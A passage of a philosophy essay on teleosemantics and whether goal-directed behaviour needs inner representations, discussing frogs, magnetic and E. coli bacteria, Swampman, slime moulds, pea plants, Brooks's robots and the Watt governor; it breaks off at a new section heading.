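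Millikan replies that what causes a state can differ from what it represents. Nutritiousness is invisible, so if a state could represent only what causes it, no animal could see anything as food. Critics object that her approach makes content absurdly specific. An infected fly may make the frog ill, and a nearby crow may eat the frog, so perhaps the state represents *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan answers that the state could have this content only if the frog's eyes received some sign of infections and crows, which they don't. This answer is reasonable, but it makes content depend partly on what the frog can detect, which was Neander's starting point.

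Papineau has to explain why the frog's state represents an insect rather than something to fill the stomach. He argues that if a frog catches a fly but can't swallow it, the prey-catching system has done its job and something else has failed. Asking what the frog wants would be simpler but probably won't work, because frogs don't seem to have desires that could guide several kinds of behaviour. Separate channels of visual information control catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities without the others.

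An invented case from Paul Pietroski raises a further problem for theories that appeal to use. Creatures called kimu evolve a state that red things trigger and that makes the kimu approach those things. At dawn they climb hills to look at the red sky, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Approaching red things has no other benefit. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the state therefore represents something like the absence of snorf. But a kimu would approach a red flag even in a crowd of snorf, and Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red.

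Papineau replies that Pietroski's intuition comes from imagining a richer creature. If kimu also used their colour vision to find apples and avoid blood, redness might well be the condition that explained their success in all these activities. This is a good reply, and it fits Ward's view that flexibility matters, because it is easier to say what a state is about when an animal does more things with it.

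Some philosophers think that what a state is about depends on both its causes and its uses. Withrington (2026), in *Teleosemántica y comunicación animal*, argues that animal signals get implausible contents if we consider only what makes the receiver's response beneficial. On his view, the content must also be something that causes the sender to signal.

Others think a little indeterminacy is harmless. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) grants that it is often vague what selection favoured, but holds that the vagueness is local and most contents fall within fairly narrow limits. The frog is still an awkward case for teleosemantics, because Neander, Millikan and Papineau largely agree about how frogs work and evolved, so it is hard to see what experiment on frogs could decide between their theories.

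### The bacterium that swims the wrong way

Some bacteria contain magnetic crystals that line them up with the earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle, as Kirschvink explains in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria*. They live where mud meets water and there is little oxygen. If something stirs up the mud and exposes them to oxygen-rich water, bacteria from the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north. The field slopes downwards in that direction, so they return to the mud. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere swim south, which also takes them down.

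A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere will swim north and therefore upwards, towards the oxygen. (Dretske discussed a similar case, in which someone misleads the bacterium with a bar magnet.) Its magnetic crystals are wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but if their function is to indicate magnetic north, they are right and the bacterium is in the wrong place. Selection favoured crystals that indicated low oxygen by indicating magnetic north, so their function alone doesn't determine which of the two they represent.

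Dretske suggested in 1986 that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect something can determinately represent it. The creature's inner state would then have no fixed list of nearer signs, such as magnetic north, to represent instead. This condition excludes the bacterium, but it also seems to exclude any perception an animal is born with, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

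On Millikan's theory, the moved bacterium misrepresents the direction of oxygen-poor water, because only the presence of such water explains why following the crystals used to help. Papineau's theory gives the same result. Neander's reasoning about the frog suggests that the bacterium correctly represents the direction of the magnetic field, since the crystals do not respond to oxygen. Shea's theory might imply that the bacterium represents nothing if the field were its only input.

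Real bacteria are more complicated than this example. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), they respond to high oxygen levels by swimming along the magnetic field, so they are sensitive to oxygen as well as to magnetism. Researchers have also found a bacterium in New England that swims in the opposite direction from most northern magnetic bacteria. If its ancestors benefited from swimming that way, its crystals may have a different function, and teleosemanticists would have to give them a different content.

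It is also doubtful that the bacterium has an inner signal. The magnetic field turns the whole cell, and the cell swims the way it is facing. Millikan can call the swimming apparatus the consumer, but nothing in the cell needs to detect the alignment and then steer.

### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so none of its parts has a selected-effect function. On standard teleosemantics, this means that none of its brain states represents anything.

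If Swampman goes out for food and finds the shop shut, it will try somewhere else. Its behaviour is as goal-directed as Davidson's. Anyone who denies that Swampman has representations must therefore accept that even very sophisticated goal-directed behaviour is possible without them.

Millikan and Neander deny that Swampman has thoughts. They say that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation really is, just as chemistry tells us what water really is. The belief that Swampman has thoughts could therefore be mistaken even if it seems obvious, as the belief that whales were fish was.

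Papineau instead grants that Swampman might have representations if it existed, and that teleosemantics would then be false. But Swampman doesn't exist, he replies, and everything that actually represents has a history of selection. He compares representations to watches. We could define a watch as any portable thing that shows the time, whatever its origin. But leaving design out of the definition would gain us nothing, because people designed every actual watch, and anyone who wants to understand how one works has to think about what its parts are for.

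This answer works better against Swampman than against the underlying worry that a state's history affects behaviour only through the state's present properties. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether teleosemantics mistakenly uses evolutionary history to explain how something works now.

Papineau's best defence is that content explains success rather than movement. Suppose you believe there are lobsters in a bay and put your traps there. Your neurons explain where you put the traps, and the truth of your belief explains why you catch lobsters. But if Swampman put out traps, we could explain its catch in the same way. This is a good reason to define functions by what a part does now. Bence Nanay defines them by what would contribute to fitness, Gualtiero Piccinini by regular contributions to an organism's goals, and others by self-maintenance. Critics have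 attacked these accounts too, particularly Nanay's.

### Too many representations?

The Swampman case suggests that teleosemantics implies too few representations, while Tyler Burge objects that it implies too many. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has them, and Shea's implies that many plants and bacteria do.

Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, gives the example of a hormone that regulates blood concentration. When human blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, releases the hormone, and the kidneys respond by lowering the concentration. The hormone has a producer, a consumer and a function, and the kidneys' response succeeds when the blood really is too concentrated. Even so, Souza Filho thinks the hormone clearly doesn't represent anything.

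Burge argues that representation should help explain something. We can explain what the magnetic bacterium does by describing its response to the field, its normal surroundings and the biological function of the response. In Burge's words, "Adding an odd use of the term 'representation' contributes nothing to explanation."

Souza Filho points out that this argument would defeat any theory that explains representation in simpler terms, since one could always use the simpler terms instead. Millikan accepts that the bacterium represents, but only "in the sort of way that zero is a number". Artiga and Shea also defend attributing representations to simple organisms.

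Burge himself requires *perceptual constancy*, the ability to represent something as the same even when sensory stimulation varies. Peter Schulte has shown that teleosemanticists can adopt this requirement by saying that the producer of a sensory representation must have a constancy mechanism. The bacterium and the hormone would then no longer count as cases of representation.

Souza Filho gives a reason for adding it. Suppose an animal runs from a predator, whatever the light and whichever way the predator is facing. We could describe a separate causal chain from each pattern of light to the animal's escape, but a list of these chains would leave out what they have in common. If the animal represents the predator, we have one explanation for all of them and can predict what the animal will do when it sees the predator from a new angle. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims away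 from light, always responds to the same kind of stimulus, so there are no varied causal chains to unify.

Constancy is a good test of whether an animal represents something in its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the animal represents a goal. An animal could recognise a predator in any light and still have only one fixed response. Ward's test of whether one state can work through different behaviours is more useful for goals. Patrick Butlin also looks at behaviour instead of constancy. He requires an "active consumer", in which one process generates behaviour and another coordinates it with the environment.

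### Directed at things without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Burge. Their view, radical enactivism, is that perception, action and even some kinds of imagination and memory have no content. They argue that teleosemantics cannot solve the "hard problem of content", which is to explain in natural terms how a state can represent things as being a certain way, and so be true or false. The number of rings in a tree correlates with its age, but the rings aren't true or false. Hutto and Myin accept that selection can give an inner state the function of responding to flies, but they deny that the state therefore represents a fly as being there.

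On their view, a frog is directed at flies without representing them. They call this basic directedness "Ur-intentionality" and use biological functions to explain how the frog's behaviour can succeed or fail. They hold that content requires social practices such as making claims in language. This is an attractive account of simple goal-directed behaviour because it keeps the functions that explain success without having to specify the content of the frog's state.

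In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) reply that Hutto and Myin conflate two demands. One is that a state with content can be true or false. Mann and Pain think Millikan's theory meets this demand because it doesn't base content on correlation. Smoke correlates with fire whether or not anyone uses it as a sign, but a signal's mapping rule exists only because its producer and consumer evolved together. A particular signal can fail to fit the rule, or fit it by luck, as when a frog's visual system misfires just as a fly passes. Mann and Pain concede that Neander's and Dretske's theories may be open to the objection.

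The other demand is that a state with content represents its object in a particular way. Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later he hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and he is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. The two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, so it seems that their contents must differ in some other way. Mann and Pain say instead that Fred has two concepts of one man, connected to different names and memories. This explains why Fred is upset, but it is a problem for realists about representation, because the explanation depends on which vehicle is active in Fred's mind and not on what it represents.

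The dispute over the frog may be partly about words. Both sides agree that the frog's state has a function and that the frog fails when no fly is there. Mann and Pain call the state false then, but Hutto and Myin do not. Mann and Pain point out that critics who say truth requires more have rarely explained what else it requires.

John Haugeland imagined birds that live among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have evolved a yellow detector that stops them attacking. A certain pattern of red and green stripes sets off the same detector, so the birds also avoid butterflies with that pattern, which are generally harmless. Haugeland denied that the whole species could be mistaking the stripes for yellow. He argued that only the detector's normal working could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to the stripes too. He thought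 that representing something objectively requires a commitment to the consistency of objects, which shows in a willingness to check a property in more than one way. Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might depend on biological functions. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that a frog that never checks anything has representations.

In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) agrees with Hutto and Myin that an organism can be directed at something without representing it, but he doesn't think this means giving up representation in perception, action and imagination. He holds that organisms are directed at things, while their mental states and the mechanisms underlying those states represent things. An organism without such mechanisms can be directed only at things that exist. On this view, a bacterium could seek oxygen-poor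 water without representing it, but seeking something that doesn't exist, such as the Holy Grail, would require representation.

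## How simple can a goal-seeking organism be?

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a better test of whether simple organisms have representations than the magnetic bacterium, which may have no internal signal that could count as one. *E. coli* finds food through a chain of chemical signals that biologists understand in detail, and one part of the chain works rather like a memory.

### How a bacterium finds food

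*E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella, of which it has about six. When they rotate anticlockwise, the cell runs forward for about a second. When they rotate clockwise, it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up facing a random new direction, on average 60 degrees from the old one. The cell can't control this direction, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient is rising. Its runs up the gradient therefore last longer than its runs down, and it gradually drifts towards higher concentrations, which biologists call chemotaxis.

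The cell is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends. As van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken explain in *Principles of minimal cognition* (2006), it compares concentrations over time instead. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, describe the steps:

1. A nutrient molecule binds to one of the thousands of sensor proteins in the cell's membrane. (Biologists call these proteins receptors, but not in Ramsey's sense.)
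2. The sensor changes shape, which makes an enzyme attached to it, CheA, less active.
3. CheA then attaches fewer phosphate groups to a protein called CheY.
4. CheY carrying a phosphate group makes the flagella rotate clockwise. With less of it around, the cell tumbles less.

A second, slower process lets the cell respond to changes in concentration. Without it, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble, whether conditions were getting better or worse. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical groups called methyl groups to the sensors, which makes the sensors more active and so cancels the effect of the nutrient. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Both enzymes are slow, so the number of methyl groups lags a few seconds behind the nutrient concentration. The cell can compare the current concentration with the earlier one because the sensors' activity depends on both the nutrient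 bound to them and the number of methyl groups.

*Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2004) explains why the cancelling works so well. Let *a* be the activity of the sensors and *m* the number of methyl groups on them. In a simplified model,

d*m*/d*t* = *R*(*a*) − *B*(*a*),

where *R* is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups and *B* the rate at which CheB removes them. CheR works on inactive sensors, so *R* falls as *a* rises. CheB works on active ones, so *B* rises. The two rates are equal at only one level of activity, *a*\*. The concentration of nutrient appears in neither rate, so whatever the concentration, *m* changes until the activity returns to *a*\* and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, call such a system a "derivative sensor", because it responds to changes and ignores a steady level.

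Krembel and colleagues tested how much the methyl groups matter. One of the main sensors has four sites where methyl groups can attach, and the researchers made all 16 combinations of blocked and open sites. They then grew colonies in a gradient of an attractant that the cells can sense but don't digest. Colonies with the normal sensor spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it, while those with all four sites blocked spread equally in both directions. Each open site extended the range of concentrations the cell could respond to by slightly less than a factor of ten. Blocking a site also makes the sensor less sensitive, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of losing the methyl groups, but it is good evidence that the cell uses them.

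### Does the bacterium represent the past?

A realist can say that the number of methyl groups represents the concentration a few seconds ago. Pamela Lyon argues in *The cognitive cell* that bacteria have memory in the ordinary sense of retaining information long enough to affect behaviour. In bacterial chemotaxis, this can be from a few seconds to more than five minutes. The memory also seems to last from one run to the next. Some models assumed that a tumble erases it, but Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri point out in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* (2011) that experiments don't support this.

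The methyl groups also seem to allow for error. After a sudden large rise in concentration, the cell can take minutes to adapt. If the methyl groups' function is to track the concentration a few seconds ago, their level is wrong until the cell adapts. Because activity always returns to *a*\*, each steady concentration requires its own level of methylation. This fits the idea in control theory that a good regulator contains a model of what disturbs it.

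An anti-representationalist can accept all the biochemistry and reply that CheR and CheB respond only to whether a sensor is active. A thermostat would behave similarly if its dial slowly moved towards the room's current temperature, because the heating would come on only when the room had recently cooled. The dial's position would carry information about the past, but we could explain everything the thermostat did by describing the dial, the metal strip and the switch. Similarly, the bacterium can't use its methyl groups for anything except adjusting its sensors. It can't use them to return to a spot where the concentration was higher a minute ago, for example.

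Whether the methyl groups represent anything therefore depends on which standard we choose. They probably meet Hacohen's, which requires only that they have the function of tracking something. They don't meet standards that require offline use, like the one Lee and Calder discuss for maps, and it is hard to see how they would meet Burge's requirement of perceptual constancy.

It is much clearer that *E. coli* doesn't represent its goal. In Rosenblueth and colleagues' terms, the nutrient has no target value *g*, since the cell keeps climbing as long as the concentration keeps rising. The feedback instead holds the activity of the cell's own sensors steady. CheY with its phosphate group is a good example of what Ward calls a trigger, because all it does is make the flagella rotate clockwise. Yet Lee and McShea found both persistence and plasticity in bacteria climbing a gradient. So even if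 we call the methyl groups a memory, *E. coli* shows that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a representation of the goal.

### Cognition without a brain

Some philosophers and biologists think we should call what the bacterium does cognition anyway. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela went furthest. They described living things as *autopoietic*, meaning that they continually produce and maintain themselves, and held that anything that does this is cognitive. Van Duijn and colleagues object that this leaves no difference between the cognitive processes of a rabbit and those of a carrot. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators require a nervous system for cognition, because it lets an organism sense and act without waiting for its slower metabolism.

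Van Duijn and colleagues take a position between these two. They say minimal cognition requires a mechanism that links sensing to movement in an organism that maintains itself. The signalling chain in *E. coli* qualifies. It needs energy from the cell's metabolism, but it is organised separately and does a job similar to a nervous system's. Their definition doesn't mention representation. They suspect that treating human reasoning as the standard makes us lump together all the animals that fall short of it, even though a nematode worm and an octopus can do very different things.

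The research programme of *basal cognition* developed from work like this. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, stress that it is a way of studying cognition and doesn't set a minimum for what counts as cognitive. Following Lyon, they compare it to the study of respiration. Biologists know what respiration does for an organism, so they can study the many ways organisms respire. Researchers in basal cognition likewise ask what sensing, memory and decision-making do for a living thing, and leave open whether neurons, chemical signals or something else carries out these functions.

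### The slime mould's choice

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons, and it can grow large enough to cover a dinner plate. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave it a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has two slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates and has to decide how long to try both before sticking with one.

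For the slime mould, the machines were two strips, each 31 millimetres long, leading in opposite directions from a starting block. Each strip was made of one-millimetre blocks of jelly, some plain and some containing oats. In the basic version, one strip had four blocks with food and the other had eight. The researchers spaced the food evenly in some trials and randomly in others. They photographed the cells every ten minutes for up to two days, and counted the strip whose end a cell reached first as that cell's choice.

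When the strips were equally good, the cells explored both equally. When one was better, most cells explored both for a while and then kept to the better one. They stopped exploring after about seven blocks if the food was evenly spaced and after about eleven if it was random. In many of the random trials, the worse strip had more food near the start, but most cells still ended up on the better one. In the hardest version, both strips had eight blocks with food, but one had twice as much oat in total. The cells stopped exploring after about twelve blocks and again usually chose the better strip.

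Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules with the cells' movements. The best was

*P*(right) = *A*<sub>R</sub> / (*A*<sub>L</sub> + *A*<sub>R</sub>),

where *A*<sub>R</sub> and *A*<sub>L</sub> are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and the left, plus one each. A cell that has found three on the right and one on the left therefore goes right with probability 4/6, or about 67 per cent. A rule on which the cell just moved towards the nearest food did badly, so the cell's past finds must have made a difference.

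The rule describes what the slime mould does but not how, so it doesn't establish that the cell keeps a count of the food on each side. Reid and colleagues point out that the cell could follow the rule without any central calculation. Each part of the cell pulses, and parts touching food pulse faster, which makes their neighbours speed up and draws fluid towards the food. If finding food strengthens this flow, more of the cell will move to the side with more food. The cell must preserve the effect of earlier finds somehow, perhaps just in the width of the tubes that carry the fluid. To find out whether any such state represents the food, researchers would need to change it directly and see what the cell does. Each cell took part only once, so the experiment doesn't show learning from one trial to the next.

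### A pea plant reaches for a stick

Climbing plants swing their growing tips in slow circles until they meet something to hold on to. In *Motor cognition in plants*, Bonato, Castiello and colleagues (2024) review experiments from their own laboratory in which they filmed pea plants climbing. In one experiment, each plant had a thin stick, a thick stick, a photograph of a stick, or nothing nearby. Plants with a real stick turned towards it. Before touching it, they moved their tendrils faster and opened them wider if the stick was thin than if it was thick. Plants with a photograph or nothing kept circling until they collapsed.

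The plants seem to get their information from their roots. When the researchers lifted the stick out of the soil, the plants could neither find it nor adjust to its thickness. The researchers also used sticks that differed in thickness above and below the ground. When the stick was thin below and thick above, the tendrils moved as they normally would towards a thin stick, which looks like a mistake about the part they were going to grasp. When it was thick below and thin above, they also moved as they would towards a thin stick. Bonato and colleagues suggest that a plant prepared for the harder task of grasping a thick stick can easily adapt to a thin one. That may be right, but then only the first arrangement supports the idea that plants can be misled.

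Bonato and colleagues prefer an explanation without representations. On their view, contact with the surroundings changes the internal balance that a plant maintains, and the plant acts to keep within the new limits. The well-controlled behaviour that an observer sees is just the plant regulating itself. They call this "cognitive but not representational", though they don't rule out some form of representation in the plant's cells or metabolism.

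This explanation fits awkwardly with the rest of their review. They say that an action is goal-directed when an expectation of a desired outcome drives it, and they attribute intentions to pea plants, and even shared intentions to two plants that intertwine. An expectation of an outcome is very hard to distinguish from a representation of it. The films are evidence that pea plants adjust to a stick before they touch it, but a signal from the roots that changes how the tendrils grow could explain this without any expectation.

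### Goals that come from staying alive

If neither the bacterium nor the plant represents its goal, we need some other reason to say that the goal belongs to the organism and not just to the observer. Standard teleosemantics appeals to natural selection. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, appeal instead to how an organism maintains itself now. On their view, the heart has the function of pumping blood because it and the rest of the body, including the liver and lungs, depend on each other to keep going. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from its first beat, even though he has no evolutionary history.

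They apply the same idea to behaviour. An animal's habits support one another and together make up its way of life, and particular goals matter because they help to keep that way of life going. On this view, a goal guides the animal without being a picture of the future inside it, much as a hollow in a surface shapes the path of a rolling ball without pushing it from behind. Mathematicians call a state that a system tends towards in this way an *attractor*.

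Goals can't simply be attractors, though. If a system's goal were wherever it ended up, it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore say that the surface must change once the animal has reached the goal, so that it moves on to something else. They also require that the behaviour start because of the goal, and that it be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to other means. Finally, failure must make a difference, for example by leading the animal to adjust, try another way or give up for the sake of another goal, rather than endlessly repeat the same failed movement.

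Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make at around 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in one place several times, and the baby finds it. The experimenter then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches, and after a few seconds the baby reaches for the old place. They explain the error as a conflict between a habit of reaching for the old place and a short-term memory of the new one. The behaviour still has a goal, because the baby is trying to get the toy.

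This account explains failure well without depending on the distant past. But it was designed for animals with nervous systems and muscles, and *E. coli* does not easily meet its conditions. The bacterium compensates when it drifts the wrong way, but it never reaches a point where it has succeeded and turns to something else.

The account also doesn't clearly do without representation. Barandiaran and Rama say that the possible outcomes must somehow be implicit in the action as it unfolds, and they allow that some theorists would explain this by representations. They also discuss unreachable goals, which were a problem for the feedback theory. A migrating bird may fly to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, and a musician may practise for years hoping to play in a concert hall that no longer exists. The bird's navigation could lead it to the old site without representing the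 site as a breeding ground. It is harder to see what could direct the musician's practice towards that hall except a state that stands for it.

### Would an oil droplet qualify?

If simple organisms can be cognitive, perhaps some things that aren't alive can be too. Chemists have made oil droplets that swim through alkaline water. A reaction at the droplet's surface produces acid, which makes the surface tension uneven, and the resulting flow moves the droplet. Brancazio and Meyer describe how these droplets follow chemical gradients and find the shortest way through a maze with an attractant at the end. The droplets also leave trails of waste that affect where they go next.

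The philosopher Patrick McGivern argues that this forces anyone who uses droplets as simple models of cognition to either accept that droplets are cognitive or concede that they aren't good models. Brancazio and Meyer reject this choice. They use "cognition" here to mean linking sensing and movement in a way that serves the system's own needs, which the droplet's movements don't do. A slime mould also leaves a trail and avoids it, which saves it from searching the same ground twice. Unlike the droplets in these studies, it stops avoiding the trail when no fresh ground is left.

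Matthew Egbert, who models simple life-like systems, suggests that droplets might be very simple agents that act to satisfy their own needs, because the reaction at a droplet's surface drives it towards places where that reaction goes faster. Brancazio and Meyer answer that any benefit is accidental, because the droplet as a whole doesn't regulate its movement.

The dispute about needs concerns what the droplet's movement is for, not what is inside the droplet. Brancazio and Meyer think droplets are useful because they do things that people had expected to require inner representations. A droplet can get through a maze, so getting through a maze is not, by itself, evidence of an inner map.

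### Is any of this cognition?

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks researchers who study basal cognition use the word "cognition" too broadly. According to Sims's *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Adams holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content, such as the thought that there is food to the left. Bacteria and plants process sensory information and respond in built-in ways, and Adams thinks calling this cognition only confuses cognitive science.

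Sims replies that cognitive scientists already study many things that don't involve concepts. He agrees with Adams that cognition requires states that are about something, but thinks this comes in degrees, depending on how far into the future a state can be directed. The simplest of these states prepare an organism for conditions it is about to meet. This is a reasonable reply to Adams, but it gives simple organisms states with content, which Bonato and colleagues' explanation of pea plants was meant to avoid. *E. coli* also may not meet even this standard. Continuing a run because the concentration has been rising usually helps the bacterium, but the mechanism uses only information about the present and the recent past.

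Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, shares the worry that if every kind of responsiveness counts as cognition, calling something cognitive will no longer explain anything about it. He prefers to study *coordination*, which is how an organism regulates its parts and its behaviour as a whole in response to signals. Biologists can trace how coordination evolved without first deciding whether it involves representation.

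Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that nobody can at present settle what counts as cognition. Philosophers have looked for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all and only cases of cognition meet. Everyday opinion can't supply one, because people disagree and their intuitions are often a poor guide to science. Cognitive science can't either, because it consists of competing research traditions. Some treat cognition as computation over symbols, others as the activity of a self-organising system that may include the body and its surroundings. Facchin thinks these traditions are equally legitimate but define cognition in contradictory ways, so we can neither combine their definitions nor pick one without begging the question. Researchers within the same tradition also disagree. Among those who see cognition as a kind of prediction, some find it in all living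 things and others only in those that can consider alternatives to what is actually happening.

Facchin doesn't expect more evidence to help settle the dispute, because realists and anti-representationalists can each explain the same findings in their own terms. The methyl groups in *E. coli* support his view, since the two sides can agree about what every enzyme does and still disagree about whether the cell represents the past. But biologists can discover without defining cognition that those methyl groups affect only how often the cell tumbles, and that nothing in the cell specifies how much food it is looking for.

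## How far do machines without internal models get?

Engineers know what they put into a machine, whereas biologists had to work out what each part of *E. coli* does. If a machine with no model of its surroundings behaves in a goal-directed way, then such behaviour doesn't require a model. The remaining question is how much behaviour machines like this can produce.

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary toy vehicles. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front, one on each side, and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. If *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>R</sub> are the left and right readings and *k* is a positive constant, the wheel speeds are

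*v*<sub>L</sub> = *k s*<sub>R</sub> and *v*<sub>R</sub> = *k s*<sub>L</sub>.

The vehicle turns left at a rate proportional to *v*<sub>R</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>, which equals *k*(*s*<sub>L</sub> − *s*<sub>R</sub>). A lamp on the left gives the left sensor more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. When it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it goes straight ahead. It speeds up as it gets closer. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away from the lamp. Braitenberg called the first vehicle aggressive and the second a coward, and they might seem that way to someone who couldn't see the wiring.

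If you move the lamp, the first vehicle changes course and still reaches it, but if you switch the lamp off, the wheels stop. The difference between the two sensor readings works like the error in a feedback system, although no part of the vehicle stores a target.

### Robots built in layers

In the 1980s, roboticists usually built clever robots to construct a description of the room, use it to plan a series of actions, and then carry out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, left out the description. He wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need a copy.

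Brooks built his robots in layers. Each layer connected sensors to motors and produced its own behaviour. Engineers could add a layer without changing the ones below, and the new layer could briefly block or replace their signals. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined force. A second layer added a pull in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made the robot head for distant places. Allen could therefore cross a room and steer round people without planning a route.

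Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. It had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system for finding can-shaped objects, and an arm controlled by 15 behaviours that sent no messages to one another. When the laser system found a can, it turned the robot until the arm was in front of the can, but it didn't signal to the arm. The arm started to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. Sensors on the arm then located the can and guided the hand down around it. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed.

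Herbert coped well with surprises because no step depended on an expectation about the one before. If someone put a can straight into its hand, Herbert would pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself. It also found cans on many different cluttered desks.

Brooks says that "seemingly goal-directed behavior" emerges in these robots from simpler behaviours that have no goal. "Seemingly" is too cautious if goal-directed behaviour just means reaching an end by varying means, because Herbert did that. But Herbert had no state that stood for having a can. The beam between its fingers, for example, was a trigger, since breaking it had only one effect.

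One of Brooks's robots, Toto, did build a map, which is Brooks's own word for it. Toto had 12 sonars and a compass. Whenever it came across a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of a set of identical small programs assigned itself to that landmark and linked itself to the programs for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a particular place, activation spread through the links from the program for that place and guided the robot there from wherever it was.

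Toto's active program also seems to meet Ward's test for representing a goal, because the same state could produce different routes to the same place. The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation*, which shares its title with a paper by Brooks, quotes his complaint that critics misread him as ruling out all representation. He allows "representations which are partial models of the world", but says "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine". Toto seems to conflict with that rejection. Brooks could reply that Toto's goal isn't explicit, since it is only activity in one part of a network and no central planner uses it. But Ward's test doesn't require a central planner, so Herbert is better evidence than Toto that a robot can do without a represented goal.

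### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a much older machine to argue that cognition might not involve representations. Early steam engines changed speed whenever the steam pressure or the load changed. One way to keep the speed steady would be to follow a set of instructions: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the steam valve, adjust it, and repeat. Each step would use a symbol for some quantity, such as the speed.

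James Watt's governor does the same job without calculating anything. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which two arms hang, each with a heavy ball at the end. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, so the valve lets in less steam and the engine slows. When the engine slows too much, the arms fall and the valve opens.

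Van Gelder described the arms with a differential equation, which states how a quantity changes from moment to moment. If *θ* is the angle between the arms and the spindle and *ω* is the engine's speed, then

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*,

where *n* depends on the gearing, *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward swing, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and so on *θ*. The two equations together explain how the governor behaves without describing anything as a symbol or a message. This is a *dynamical explanation*: it describes how the parts of a system, often including its surroundings, continuously change one another.

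Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because we can explain the governor fully without saying so and because many things correlate without representing each other. The correlation is also imperfect. At a steady speed, the arms settle where cos *θ* = *g*/(*l n*²*ω*²), so once the engine is turning fast enough to lift them, each speed has its own angle. But if the speed suddenly changes, the arms take time to catch up, and until they do, the angle doesn't match the speed. Van Gelder thought the angle and the speed depend on each other too closely for one simply to stand for the other.

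The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the flywheel's speed. The valve has no direct contact with the flywheel and responds only to the arms. The governor works because the angle rises and falls with the speed and the linkage uses the angle to set the valve. On this view, the angle carries information about the speed to the valve. Bechtel's supporters could also cite the lag in their favour, because the angle is then briefly wrong about the speed, and a representation must be capable of being wrong.

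Both sides agree about how the governor works but disagree about how much a state must do to represent something. Bechtel's standard is close to Hacohen's, on which a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. On the stricter standard of Ramsey's job description challenge, the arms are just a relay between the flywheel and the valve. But even if Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms represents the engine's actual speed, not its target speed. The target speed depends on the gearing, the length of the arms and the way the linkage sets the valve, and nothing in the governor represents it. The governor therefore shows that a machine can keep to a target without representing it, whether or not the angle represents the actual speed.

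### An agent that sorts falling shapes

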